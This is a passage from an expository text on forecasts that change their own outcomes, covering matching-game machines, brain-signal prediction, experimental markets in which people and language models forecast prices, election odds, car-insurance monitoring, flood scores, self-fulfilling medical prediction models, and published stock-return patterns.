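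The machines were predictable too. When their builders connected them through an umpire machine for several thousand games, Shannon's smaller machine beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues found a similar margin in simulations, then wrote a program that looks for longer patterns in its opponent's play. In games of 100 rounds, it won 57% of rounds against Shannon's machine and 55% against Hagelbarger's. They also tried it on people, but considered those results too variable to report. The contests are consistent with the theory of the matching game, in which extra computing power helps only against an opponent who departs from random play. The theory doesn't predict that people would depart from random play so readily when they could have protected themselves by flipping a coin.

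### Outwitting a computer that reads brain signals

*New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”* (2016), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, describes experiments in which brain scans predicted which of two actions a person would choose, in some cases seven seconds before the person was aware of choosing. The predictions were right 60% to 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A commenter points out that Lages and Jaworska reached about 60% in 2012 from people's previous choices alone. Some of the accuracy of the brain-scan predictions may therefore come from the same habits that Shannon's machine used.

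In those experiments, people had no chance to react to the prediction. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues ran a study that gave people that chance. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of work with the same equipment, describes it as a duel. Ten people watched a light on a screen and had a foot button on the floor. They won a point for pressing it while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red. A computer monitored each person's readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. When the computer detected the change, it turned the light red. The red light was in effect a public forecast that the person was about to press, and anyone who made it come true lost a point.

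In an earlier stage, when the light turned red at random, about two thirds of trials ended with a winning press. Only about one third did when the computer was reading brain signals. In roughly 20% of trials, people pressed despite the red light, and in about 15% they started to move but stopped before reaching the button. In the rest, they showed no sign of moving.

Whether people could defy the forecast depended on when the light turned red. If it turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before their leg muscles became active, they hardly ever moved. If it turned red later, they could not avoid starting to move, though they sometimes stopped before pressing.

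In 40% of trials in these later stages, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these hidden predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the person moved and pressed the button. When the computer showed its prediction that early, the person almost never moved. Showing people this kind of forecast could therefore make it fail, as with the diner and the sealed envelope.

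Trials with a hidden prediction continued until the person pressed the button, so a false alarm would look like a successful prediction made very early. To check for false alarms, the researchers looked at a second brain signal that accompanies preparation for movement. It was present when the computer had turned the light red and the person stayed still, but absent when the light had turned red at random. At least some of the people who stayed still had therefore been about to move and had cancelled.

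*Why Evolution Is True* objects that the 200 milliseconds may be the time people need to see a light and stop their leg. That matters for the debate about free will, but every contrarian agent, including the box with two lights, needs time to read the forecast. The theorems usually leave out this delay, which a predictor could exploit. If it announced "your foot is about to move" 100 milliseconds in advance, it would usually be right, even about someone determined to prove it wrong. The limit depends on the method. *Probing for Intentions*, a discussion of ways to time decisions, cites an experiment that found a limit of about 130 milliseconds.

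The study had only ten participants, and their task was very simple. *Free Will and Neuroscience* notes that the computer predicted whether and when people would move, not what they would do. The computer's success is therefore little evidence of how well a brain scan would predict a choice between an apple and a pear.

### Markets in which forecasts set the price

Unlike the players in these contests, who wanted the predictor to be wrong, people in a market want their own forecasts to be right, but those forecasts help determine the price. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues tested whether people in this position find the fixed point in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009). They divided 78 people into 13 groups of six and paid them for accurate forecasts of a price in an artificial market. They describe the design in an earlier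 report, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004).

The game lasted 50 rounds. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not each other's. After each round a computer calculated the price *p* from the group's average forecast *a*, using one of two rules:

- Negative feedback: *p* = (20/21)(123 − *a*) + ε
- Positive feedback: *p* = (20/21)(*a* + 3) + ε

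Here ε is a small random disturbance, typically about half a unit. The negative rule works like Grunberg and Modigliani's market, where a high forecast leads to a low price. The positive rule represents a market for shares or houses, where buyers who expect a high price push it up. Both rules have a single fixed point, at 60.

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports that under negative feedback, groups typically settled at 60 within ten rounds, after large swings in the first few. Of the three positive-feedback groups it plots, one reached 60 by the end after substantial swings, one never settled, and one kept oscillating slightly above 60. According to *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024), which compares theories of how people learn to forecast, experiments of this kind usually show the same contrast between the two kinds of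 market.

The payments help to explain it. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and the reward fell with the square of the error until it reached zero at an error of 7. If we ignore the random disturbance and suppose that all six people make the same forecast, the results are:

| Everyone forecasts | Price under negative feedback | Points each | Price under positive feedback | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
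| 40 | 79.0 | 0 | 41.0 | 1,276 |
| 50 | 69.5 | 0 | 50.5 | 1,294 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 1,300 | 60.0 | 1,300 |
| 90 | 31.4 | 0 | 88.6 | 1,246 |

For the same shared forecast, the error is 41 times as large under negative feedback as under positive feedback. A group that agrees on the wrong price under negative feedback earns nothing, so its members have to change their forecasts. Under positive feedback, a group that agrees on 90 is nearly right and earns almost full pay. Cars Hommes, one of the experimenters, calls such outcomes "almost self-fulfilling" in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* (2013).

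If everybody forecast the previous price, the price would approach 60 slowly under either rule, closing a twenty-first of the distance each round. A price that started 20 units away would still be 12 away after ten rounds, and less than 2 away after fifty. People under negative feedback, who ignored trends, did better. Many people under positive feedback did worse because they expected trends to continue. On average, people under positive feedback added about two thirds of the most recent price change to their forecasts.

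A 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues made a small change to the positive rule and produced much larger errors. The price in each round now depended on forecasts of the *next* round's price, so participants had to forecast two rounds ahead. They knew the asset's dividend (3 per round) and the interest rate (5%), which was enough to calculate its value, 3/0.05 = 60. The experimenters rejected any forecast above 1,000, but mentioned this limit only to participants who tried to exceed it.

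*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) counts a bubble whenever the price stays above 300 for at least three rounds. By that standard, five of the six human groups produced one, and the average peak was about 790. A group can make correct forecasts during a bubble. If everyone expects the price's excess over 60 to grow by 5% a round, it does, whatever the starting excess, until the price reaches the limit. But in four of the five human bubbles, prices rose faster than that, and 69% of participants made systematically biased forecasts. They were following a trend that their own forecasts had created, rather than agreeing on a different correct forecast as the depositors in a bank run can.

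These experiments isolate the effect of feedback well, since the two rules in the 2009 study differ in little else. They are weaker evidence of how large bubbles are in real markets, where people trade with their own money and can bet against a price they think is too high. Participants in the experiments only made forecasts, and none could profit from being the first to expect a fall.

### Language models as forecasters

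Several researchers have repeated these experiments with language models in place of people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in each market of the 2009 design and told them which kind of feedback to expect. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 settled at 60 in 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 in about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings. Both models followed trends only under positive feedback, as people do, but their strategies varied less than people's. But GPT-4 failed to settle in either market when it had access to its reasoning from only one earlier round.

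The models' written explanations show how one bubble ended. At the turning point, a copy of GPT-3.5 predicted in its explanation that the price would rise further, but its numerical forecast was 2.5 units below its previous one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the randomness built into the model's answers. The price stopped rising, and the other copies gradually treated this as the start of a decline.

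Saxena and colleagues ran the 2008 design with 15 newer models, using six copies of the same model in each market. Some of the results, with average peaks calculated from their figures, are:

| Participants | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 790 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 95 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 |
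| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 |

Five models produced bubbles and three settled at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but their forecasts were mostly biased. Forecasts did not improve steadily with model ability. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extrapolate a trend but tend not to work out the value of 60. In their account, weaker models cannot extrapolate well enough to start a bubble, and stronger ones work out the value. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, its bubbles disappeared.

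The outcome was much harder to predict when six different models shared a market. Only two of the six had formed bubbles in markets made up only of their own copies, but bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs with all six. In some of those runs, prices were fairly calm for 25 rounds before the bubble.

A forecast of 60 is correct only if the others forecast 60 too. To see how the stronger models handle this, Saxena and colleagues put one copy of Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash also tried to predict what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points per round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini, but it made the price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini made them smaller. A forecaster paid for accuracy can similarly do harm by forecasting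 well. Neither model came close to the maximum of 1,300 points, which it could earn only by anticipating the others perfectly.

### Election odds and the decision to vote

Simon's theorem about polls assumes that voters' reactions change gradually with the published forecast. Survey experiments can measure those reactions by randomly assigning people to see different forecasts. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) studied whether it matters how a forecaster presents the same race. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have an 87% chance of winning, which looks far more decisive.

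In their first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the preferred candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the chance of winning, and some saw both. People who read that the candidate would get 55% of the vote expected a vote share of 56.5% on average, while those who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%. Nearly one in ten of those who saw only a chance of winning gave almost the same number as their estimate of the vote share, probably because they confused the two. People react to what they think a forecast means, whereas the response functions in the theorems depend on the forecast as published.

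About 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. People can say this without giving anything up, so Westwood and colleagues ran a second experiment in which voting cost money. They assigned 1,171 people to teams for five rounds of a game. Each person started with $15 and could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a chance of winning. They believed these came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had drawn both numbers at random.

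People voted less when the stated odds were further from even. Odds 20 points from even, such as 70%, lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and odds 40 points from even lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The researchers detected no effect of the stated vote share.

People may still respond to vote shares. Each point further from an even race lowered voting by an estimated 0.13 percentage points for vote share and 0.17 for odds, though the vote-share estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. But the same race can be many more points from even in odds than in vote share. A candidate with 55% of the vote and an 87% chance of winning is 5 points from even in vote share and 37 in odds. By these estimates, publishing the odds would lower voting by about 6 percentage points and publishing the vote share by less than 1.

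The players did not behave as game theory assumes. A decisive vote turns a $2 loss into a $2 gain, so paying $1 to vote makes sense only if the chance of being decisive is above 25%. In a group of a hundred people who all vote, the chance is well below that even when support is evenly split. Many people voted anyway, and in a follow-up, telling players that their group had about 32 members or about 512 made no detectable difference. Players seem to have used the published odds to judge roughly whether the race was still open.

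This game measures how a forecast affects turnout, but not whether it changes the winner. If equal proportions of both sides' supporters stay at home, the vote shares stay the same. A forecast defeats itself only if it discourages the leader's supporters more, and the researchers found no such difference between the teams in the game. They suspect it existed in 2016, because forecasts of Hillary Clinton's victory mostly reached left-leaning audiences, but testing that requires data from real elections. Their analysis also fits a straight line to people's reactions, so it cannot show whether voting drops suddenly at certain odds. If it does, any forecast a pollster published could turn out to be wrong.

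Forecasts can change what people want as well as whether they vote for it. In a Stanford experiment, a diverse national sample saw randomly chosen figures about three public policies. Some people saw a level of public support, as in a poll, and others saw a probability that the policy would pass. The probabilities had no effect on people's own views of the policies. Polls showing low public support reduced people's support, but polls showing high public support did not increase it.

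This result differs from that of the voting game, where odds had the clearer effect, because the two experiments measured different reactions. A poll shows what other people think, which may lead people to reconsider their own opinions. Odds show whether the contest is still open, which matters more to someone deciding whether to pay the cost of taking part. A pollster who wanted to publish a correct forecast would have to allow for both reactions, and could not assume that the reactions found for three policies would be equally strong for a fourth.

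## Data from insurance and medicine

Insurers and doctors make forecasts about individuals, and people usually act on those forecasts before the outcome is known. A driver who looks risky may drive more carefully or pay a higher premium. A patient whom doctors expect to die may receive more treatment, or less. The records used to judge these forecasts therefore include the effects of acting on them.

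In insurance, forecasting an accident can change the records in three ways. The customer may take more care and avoid the accident. The insurer may raise the price or withdraw cover, which can cause hardship or mean that another insurer records the accident. Or the accident may happen and nobody files a claim. An insurer therefore can't tell just from a year without claims whether there were fewer accidents.

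### Drivers who agree to be monitored

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large American car insurer that offered new customers a discount for plugging a tracking device into their cars. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and could beep when a driver did something that would count against them. After monitoring a driver for up to six months, the insurer turned the data into a risk score and adjusted the price of later cover. The records include more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

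Drivers who accepted the device made fewer claims, but they might have been safer drivers anyway. Jin and Vasserman therefore compared the same drivers with and without the device, using drivers who were never monitored to allow for general trends. Before adjusting for differences between customers, their estimates give these liability claims per 1,000 drivers in six months:

| | First six months | Later periods |
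|---|---|---|
| Drivers with the device in the first six months | 32 | 39 |
| Drivers without it | 45 | 44 |

Claims rose by 7 per 1,000 after the monitored drivers returned the device, and fell by 1 per 1,000 among unmonitored drivers. This suggests that monitoring prevented about 8 claims per 1,000 drivers. Adjusting for age, car, driving record and other characteristics raises the estimate to 9, or 23% fewer claims during monitoring than afterwards. Drivers had the device for only 142 days on average, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the whole six months would have cut claims by about 30%.

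With the same adjustments, monitored drivers made 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than other drivers in the first six months. Safer driving while monitored explains 9 of the 14, or 64%. The other 5 are due to self-selection, because safe drivers were more likely to sign up. An insurer that attributed the whole gap to the device would overstate its effect by more than half. Insurers could easily make the same mistake with leak sensors in the burst-pipe example, since careful owners are probably more likely to fit one.

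A forecast also caused some of the self-selection. During the first two months, the insurer told drivers their projected discount or surcharge, and they could drop out without penalty. About 27% of those who started didn't finish, and nearly all of them left in this period. Jin and Vasserman count them as unmonitored, reasoning that they changed their minds after learning their likely result.

The scores did predict how people drive when nobody is watching. After the device was removed, the fifth of drivers with the best scores made about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst scores made about 40% more. But drivers are less careful once monitoring ends, so an insurer that assumed they would keep driving as they did while monitored would set its prices too low. In Jin and Vasserman's model, the insurer avoids this by basing each discount on the claims that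 drivers with that score make after monitoring ends.

The 30% figure is probably higher than a compulsory scheme would achieve. Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme, and those who declined may have been less able to change how they drive. The data also cannot separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing one is being monitored.

### Flood scores for people buying a home

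Home buyers can respond to a forecast by choosing a different house. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the American property site Redfin randomly divided 17.5 million users into two groups in late 2020. One group saw each home's flood score, from 1 to 10, and its chance of flooding over 30 years. The other group saw the same pages without this information.

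Among users who had been looking at high-risk homes, those who could see the flood scores were viewing homes with 12% less flood risk after two months. When they made offers, they chose homes with scores about 57% lower than those chosen by similar users who could not see them. The response was largest for homes that the new forecasts rated as high-risk but the government's flood maps did not, which suggests that buyers were reacting to new information.

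Safer driving prevents crashes, but avoiding a risky house may only change who gets flooded, because the house is as likely to flood as before and somebody else may buy it. Prices were consistent with this. High-risk homes sold for about $7,000 less when all the Redfin users viewing them could see their scores than when none could, while less risky homes sold for about $4,000 more. Fairweather and colleagues suggest that the new buyers may mind floods less or be better at protecting a house, but they couldn't observe either. The experiment therefore shows that people act on flood forecasts, but not that insurers would receive fewer claims.

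People who already own a house at risk are in the best position to protect it, but they may not believe the forecast. Fairweather and colleagues cite a survey experiment by Conell-Price and Mulder, in which owners who had underestimated their flood risk didn't change their beliefs when they learned the modelled risk.

The evidence for an effect on searches is convincing because the experiment assigned many users at random. The price effects are harder to generalise because Redfin's users accounted for only 8% of the housing market. Fairweather and colleagues calculate that prices of high-risk homes would fall by 21% if the effect grew in proportion to the number of informed buyers, but it might grow more slowly because cheaper homes would attract buyers who worry less about floods. One of the researchers works for Redfin and another does contract work for it. The public registry entry, Metcalfe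 (2024), *Expecting Climate Change*, dates from more than three years after the experiment ended, so it isn't evidence of which analyses the team planned beforehand.

### Higher prices and lost customers

A person may have little say in how an insurer or lender acts on a forecast about them. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who write that scores can create "the financial distress they claim merely to indicate". Someone with a poor score pays more for loans or insurance, or struggles to find work, which makes them more likely to run out of money. This mechanism is plausible, but the quoted passage doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

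Credit scores are more likely than insurance scores to cause the outcomes they predict. A higher interest rate can cause the default that a credit score predicts. A car insurer's score predicts claims, and a higher premium doesn't obviously make anyone crash. The premium can still cause hardship, but that doesn't make the forecast come true. The two kinds of score can also affect each other. Jin and Vasserman note that American car insurers use records of missed payments and bankruptcy to set prices, so a missed payment can raise a driver's premium, which can lead to another missed payment.

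In Jin and Vasserman's data, drivers who have recently made a claim pay 10% to 50% more when they renew, or $63 to $316 on the average six-month premium of $632. Drivers can often find a cheaper insurer, and they estimate that the average customer gives up $284 a year by not taking competitors' offers. Surcharges are therefore unlikely to ruin the typical driver. But we can't tell much from an average about drivers without savings, and liability insurance was compulsory in every state in the data. Someone who can't afford it has to drive illegally or stop driving, which could mean losing a job.

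To test the claim about credit scores, researchers would have to find similar people who received different scores or prices. Suppose a bank charges 8% interest to customers who score at least 650 and 14% to everyone else. Customers who score 649 and 650 should be almost equally likely to default if they pay the same rate. If 8% of those who score 649 default and only 5% of those who score 650 do, the higher interest rate is probably responsible for the difference. The bank's own statistics would show only that customers with low scores default more often, which would seem to confirm the scores. Charging random prices would be a cleaner test, but American insurers have to follow the pricing rules they file with regulators, who generally don't let them vary prices for reasons other than risk.

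An insurer that withdraws cover also loses the data it needs to check its forecast. Suppose it refuses to renew the policies of ten drivers because it expects them to crash, and three of them later do, while insured elsewhere. The first insurer's records won't include those crashes. If some of the ten gave up their cars instead, nobody could learn whether they would have crashed. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, calls this the "preemptive intervention problem". The people turned away can't show that the forecast was wrong either.

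Insurers can also use forecasts to help customers prevent losses. *Risk Design* (Chan, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which prediction and prevention can lower claims, but the best prevention package may attract the customers most likely to need it. Suppose an insurer has 90 low-risk customers, each with a 4% chance of a claim, and 10 high-risk customers with a 20% chance, for an average of 5.6%. It then introduces a service that halves the risk for high-risk customers, and so many more of them join that they make up half of all customers. The average chance of a claim rises to 7%, although the service works. Self-selection, which made the tracking device look better than it was, makes this useful service look harmful. Competition may then lead insurers to weaken such services, and Chan concludes that society can end up with more avoidable losses if customers can't buy the same prevention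 elsewhere.

### Crashes without claims and disputes without trials

A driver who backs into a gatepost can choose whether to tell the insurer. If the repair costs $900 and the driver has to pay the first $500, a claim would bring in $400. But if the claim raises an average premium by 20% for two years, the driver pays about $506 extra and is better off not claiming. American insurers have to publish their pricing rules, so customers can find out that insurers treat a claim as a sign of further claims. If customers respond by not reporting small accidents, the insurer's forecast of more claims will be wrong even though they drive no better.

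Jin and Vasserman describe claims for single-car accidents as "almost entirely discretionary". Partly for this reason, they study liability claims, which involve another party who will usually want compensation. The insurer also didn't use the monitoring data when handling claims, so monitored drivers had no extra reason to hide an accident. The fall in their claims therefore probably reflects a real fall in accidents.

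A forecast can also increase the number of recorded events without increasing the number that happen. When police send extra patrols to an area because a computer program predicts crime there, officers may record more offences even if people commit no more than before.

In a legal dispute, a forecast can prevent the verdict it predicts by leading the two sides to settle. Suppose a plaintiff would receive $100,000 for winning, and each side would spend $10,000 on a trial. The plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is 90% and so won't settle for less than $80,000. The defendant thinks it is 50% and won't pay more than $60,000, so they go to court. If both believed a published forecast of 70%, the plaintiff would accept anything above $60,000 and the defendant would pay up to $80,000, so they could settle. The forecaster's record would then consist largely of cases in which at least one side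 hadn't believed the forecast, and those may be the hardest cases to predict.

Forecasts can also affect whether anybody sues. Levmore's "Prediction Paradoxes and Litigation Incentives" (*Public Choice*, 2026) connects forecasting with litigation. In an earlier model by Rasmusen, plaintiffs may be able to predict a court's errors. For example, suppose every plaintiff has suffered $100 of harm and would spend $90 on a lawsuit, and the court awards $80 or $120 with equal probability. If plaintiffs can't predict the error, they expect $100 on average, so they all sue and the average award is correct. If they can predict it, only those who will receive $120 sue. The average award is then $20 too high, even though the court measures harm as accurately as before. Rasmusen concludes that how a court should adjust its awards depends on whether plaintiffs can predict its errors.

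The theory of filing and suing is therefore clearer than the evidence. The insurance data show that people have a financial reason to hide small accidents, but do not show how many do so because of a forecast.

### A cancer model that becomes more accurate by doing harm

Hospitals often adopt a prediction model because it predicts accurately in tests, and then use it to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) examines the danger of doing so. Its main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has severe side effects, so a hospital gives it only to the patients a model predicts will live longest.

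The model uses the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose the hospital used to give radiotherapy to all its patients, 100 of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survived for six months, and the treatment made no difference to them. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survived for six months, but only 20 would have without treatment.

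A model trained on these records correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%. The hospital now treats only patients with a forecast above 50%, and the results change as follows:

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Share of all survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 75% |
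| Share of all deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours | 60% | 67% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The last row shows the AUC ("area under the curve"), a common measure of how well a model tells patients apart. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only two possible forecasts, the AUC is the average of the two percentages above it in the table.

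The hospital has withdrawn the treatment from exactly the patients it helped, and 20 more of them have died. The AUC has risen because the two groups now differ more. Staff who checked only this measure would conclude that the model had improved.

A helpful model can appear to fail in the same way. Suppose 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and the two groups are the same size. The model's AUC is 0.66. Doctors then give the high-risk patients a drug that lowers their risk to 10%. The AUC drops to 0.5, because the forecasts no longer distinguish patients who have heart attacks from those who don't. A rule requiring models to maintain their AUC would exclude this model but allow the cancer model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that the US Food and Drug Administration's principles for medical software call for monitoring after deployment,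 but seem to focus on predictive performance.

A higher AUC can also be a good sign. If the hospital had previously given nobody radiotherapy and then treated the patients with the best forecasts, a rise would mean that the treatment had helped them. To interpret the change, staff need to know whom the hospital treated before and whether the predicted outcome is good.

Calibration is more informative, because the cancer model still predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% now do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it can't have changed any treatment decision that mattered. A useful model will therefore also become miscalibrated, so a calibration error shows that something has changed but not whether patients are better off.

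Retraining the model would hide even this warning. Fitted to the new records, the model would forecast 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors would continue to withhold radiotherapy, 20% of these patients would survive, and the model would be calibrated with an AUC of 0.71. For these patients, 20% is the only fixed point, because any forecast of 50% or less leads to no treatment and 20% survival, while any higher forecast leads to treatment and 40% survival. A conditional forecast of each patient's chances of survival with and without radiotherapy would have shown the hospital whom to treat.

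The theorems cover a deliberately simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, although the claim that fast-growing tumours respond better comes from medical research. Doctors do use forecasts this way in small cell lung cancer, where the Manchester score helps them avoid treating patients who are unlikely to benefit. The conditions for the problem therefore exist in practice, but this is not evidence that the score has harmed anyone.

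### Forecasts after a cardiac arrest

The problem is more severe for patients who remain in a coma after doctors have restarted their hearts. Doctors use reflexes, brain scans and recordings of brain activity to judge whether such a patient is likely to recover. If they forecast a poor outcome, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then usually dies, and the forecast is recorded as correct.

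Suppose 100 patients have a bad result on a test, and 10 of them would recover if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw life support from 90 of the patients, including 9 of the 10 who would have recovered. Only one patient recovers, so the test appears to be wrong 1% of the time when the true figure is 10%.

A worthless test can look accurate when acting on its forecast almost guarantees the predicted outcome. For example, doctors might pick 100 patients by lot and predict that none will recover, when 40 could recover if kept on life support. If the doctors then withdrew life support from 90% of the group, only about four patients would recover, and the predictions would appear to be right 96% of the time. The cancer model could look accurate only if its two groups really differed.

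More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. In the first example, one of the ten patients who stayed on life support recovered. Any number of the other 90 might have recovered if they had stayed on it, so the records are consistent with a true recovery rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. Assuming that the 90 had the same chances as the ten gives the correct answer of 10%, but only because the doctors in the example withdrew life support equally often from patients who could and couldn't recover. Real doctors are likely to continue treatment for patients who show other hopeful signs, in which case the assumption would make the test look worse than it is.

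### Finding out what would have happened

One solution is for researchers to carry out the test, hide the result from the doctors and the family, and compare it with what happens later. The people who judge whether a patient has recovered shouldn't know the result either, since it could influence their judgment. Hiding the result prevents the test from directly causing the outcome, but doctors may still withdraw life support because of other signs that tend to accompany a bad result. To remove that influence, the hospital would have to continue treatment for a fixed period regardless of those signs.

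Continuing treatment for research could mean keeping patients on life support against their known wishes. Sealing a result can also be dangerous if the result shows something treatable, such as seizures in a recording of brain activity. An independent doctor could check each result and step in when necessary, but the researchers would then lose some of the cases they wanted to study.

Testing a model with sealed forecasts shows whether it is accurate, but not whether acting on its forecasts helps. The original cancer model would pass this test perfectly, because when the hospital ignores the forecast, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, as the model predicts.

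Researchers can measure a forecast's effect by showing it to a random subset of people, as Redfin did with risk scores for homes. This works best when the groups don't affect each other, which is hard to ensure in a market. Users who saw the scores and avoided risky homes left those homes to users who couldn't see the scores. Fairweather and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on prices by comparing homes whose share of viewers with access to the scores differed by chance. Similarly, a hospital doctor who sees forecasts for half of the patients may start to treat the other half differently too.

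Redfin's users didn't know they were in an experiment, so they couldn't refuse. Some may have bought a house without a warning that others received. In Redfin's defence, the site hadn't shown flood scores to anyone before the experiment, and it showed them to all users afterwards. Hiding a forecast that doctors already rely on would be harder to justify.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the decisions that follow from a model. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals can use the model and compare what happens to their patients. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive without the model and 40% with it, so the trial would show the harm that the AUC did not. Comparing one hospital before and after it adopts a model is less reliable, because other treatments may change at the same time.

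Such trials have to be large. If researchers assigned patients individually, they would need about 385 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so assigning whole practices requires more patients. If each doctor had 20 patients in the trial, and the correlation between those patients' outcomes was 0.05, each group would need about 750.

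A trial is also ethical only if nobody has good reason to think that one of its groups will do worse, and researchers should stop it if that changes. Patients in a coma can't consent, and no ethics committee would let researchers choose at random whose life support to withdraw. Researchers could instead ask randomly chosen hospitals to wait longer than usual before deciding whether to withdraw it. If more patients recovered at those hospitals, some of the forecasts at the others were probably wrong.

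## Records of public forecasts: markets, elections and epidemics

Once a forecast has been on the evening news or in a journal that fund managers read, researchers can't hide it from some people and compare them with the rest, as a hospital can hide a test result from some of its doctors and compare their patients. They have to use a substitute for people who never heard the forecast, such as investors a few years earlier or voters in another time zone. The reliability of their results depends on how closely that group resembles the people who did hear it.

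### Stock-market patterns that investors have read about

Finance journals have published hundreds of patterns in share prices, such as the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. Each published pattern is in effect a public forecast that one group of shares will do better than another, and readers can make it wrong by trading on it. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth $110 in a year, a return of 10%. If readers bid the price up to $105 today, anyone who then buys at that price earns only 4.8%.

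McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 such patterns from 80 studies. For each pattern, they calculated the monthly profit from buying $100 of the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short $100 of the fifth with the lowest. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if their price falls.) The average profit was 58 cents in the years that the original researchers had studied, 40 cents between the end of those years and publication, and 26 cents after publication. Comparing each pattern with its own record in the years originally studied, they estimated that profits were 26% lower between those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

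A published pattern can become less profitable for two reasons. The first is that researchers look at many patterns and journals print the ones that worked, so part of the original profit was luck and disappears in new data, whether or not anybody has read the paper. The second is that readers trade on the pattern, which should start only when they learn of it. The months between the end of the data and publication, 56 on average, are therefore used to estimate the fall without such trading. Subtracting the 26% fall in that period from the 58% fall after publication leaves 32 percentage points as the effect of publication. McLean and Pontiff treat this as a minimum, because some traders read drafts and may have caused part of the earlier fall.

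This comparison works only if nothing else cut profits in the meantime, but trading became much cheaper over these decades. To allow for that, McLean and Pontiff also compared patterns with one another in the same month. Profits after publication were still 53% lower than in the original data, but the fall before publication grew to 31%, so the part due to publication shrank from 32 to about 22 percentage points. They also found more trading in the relevant shares after publication, and more short selling of those with low predicted returns, as we would expect if investors had read the papers. The timing fits that explanation less well, because profits stayed at their pre-publication level for two years after the papers came out and fell further only in the third.

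### Patterns that nobody published

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, provide a comparison group that McLean and Pontiff lacked. They used a computer to generate 29,000 ratios from company accounts without any theory. For each published pattern, they selected the ratios that had also predicted returns in the years originally studied. In later years, the published patterns kept 53% of their original profits and the selected ratios kept 51%. If publication were the main reason profits fall, the ratios should have kept more.

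The comparison is imperfect because many of the computer's patterns involve the same themes as those published in journals, such as heavy investment or new share issues. People trading on a published pattern may therefore have weakened similar unpublished ones too. The computer's patterns may also have been due more to luck than the published ones were.

A change in markets in the mid-2000s poses a bigger problem for McLean and Pontiff's estimate. Chen and colleagues took the computer's strongest patterns from 1963 to 1980 and found them, on average, just as profitable from 1981 to 2004. After 2004, profits fell to 40% of their original level. Among published patterns that the original papers did not explain as a reward for risk, profits fell by an estimated 42% after the end of the data, but this fall vanishes once Chen and colleagues allow for a general drop after 2004. Electronic trading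 and the internet spread in those years while journals kept publishing, so we cannot tell from the dates alone which of these caused the drop.

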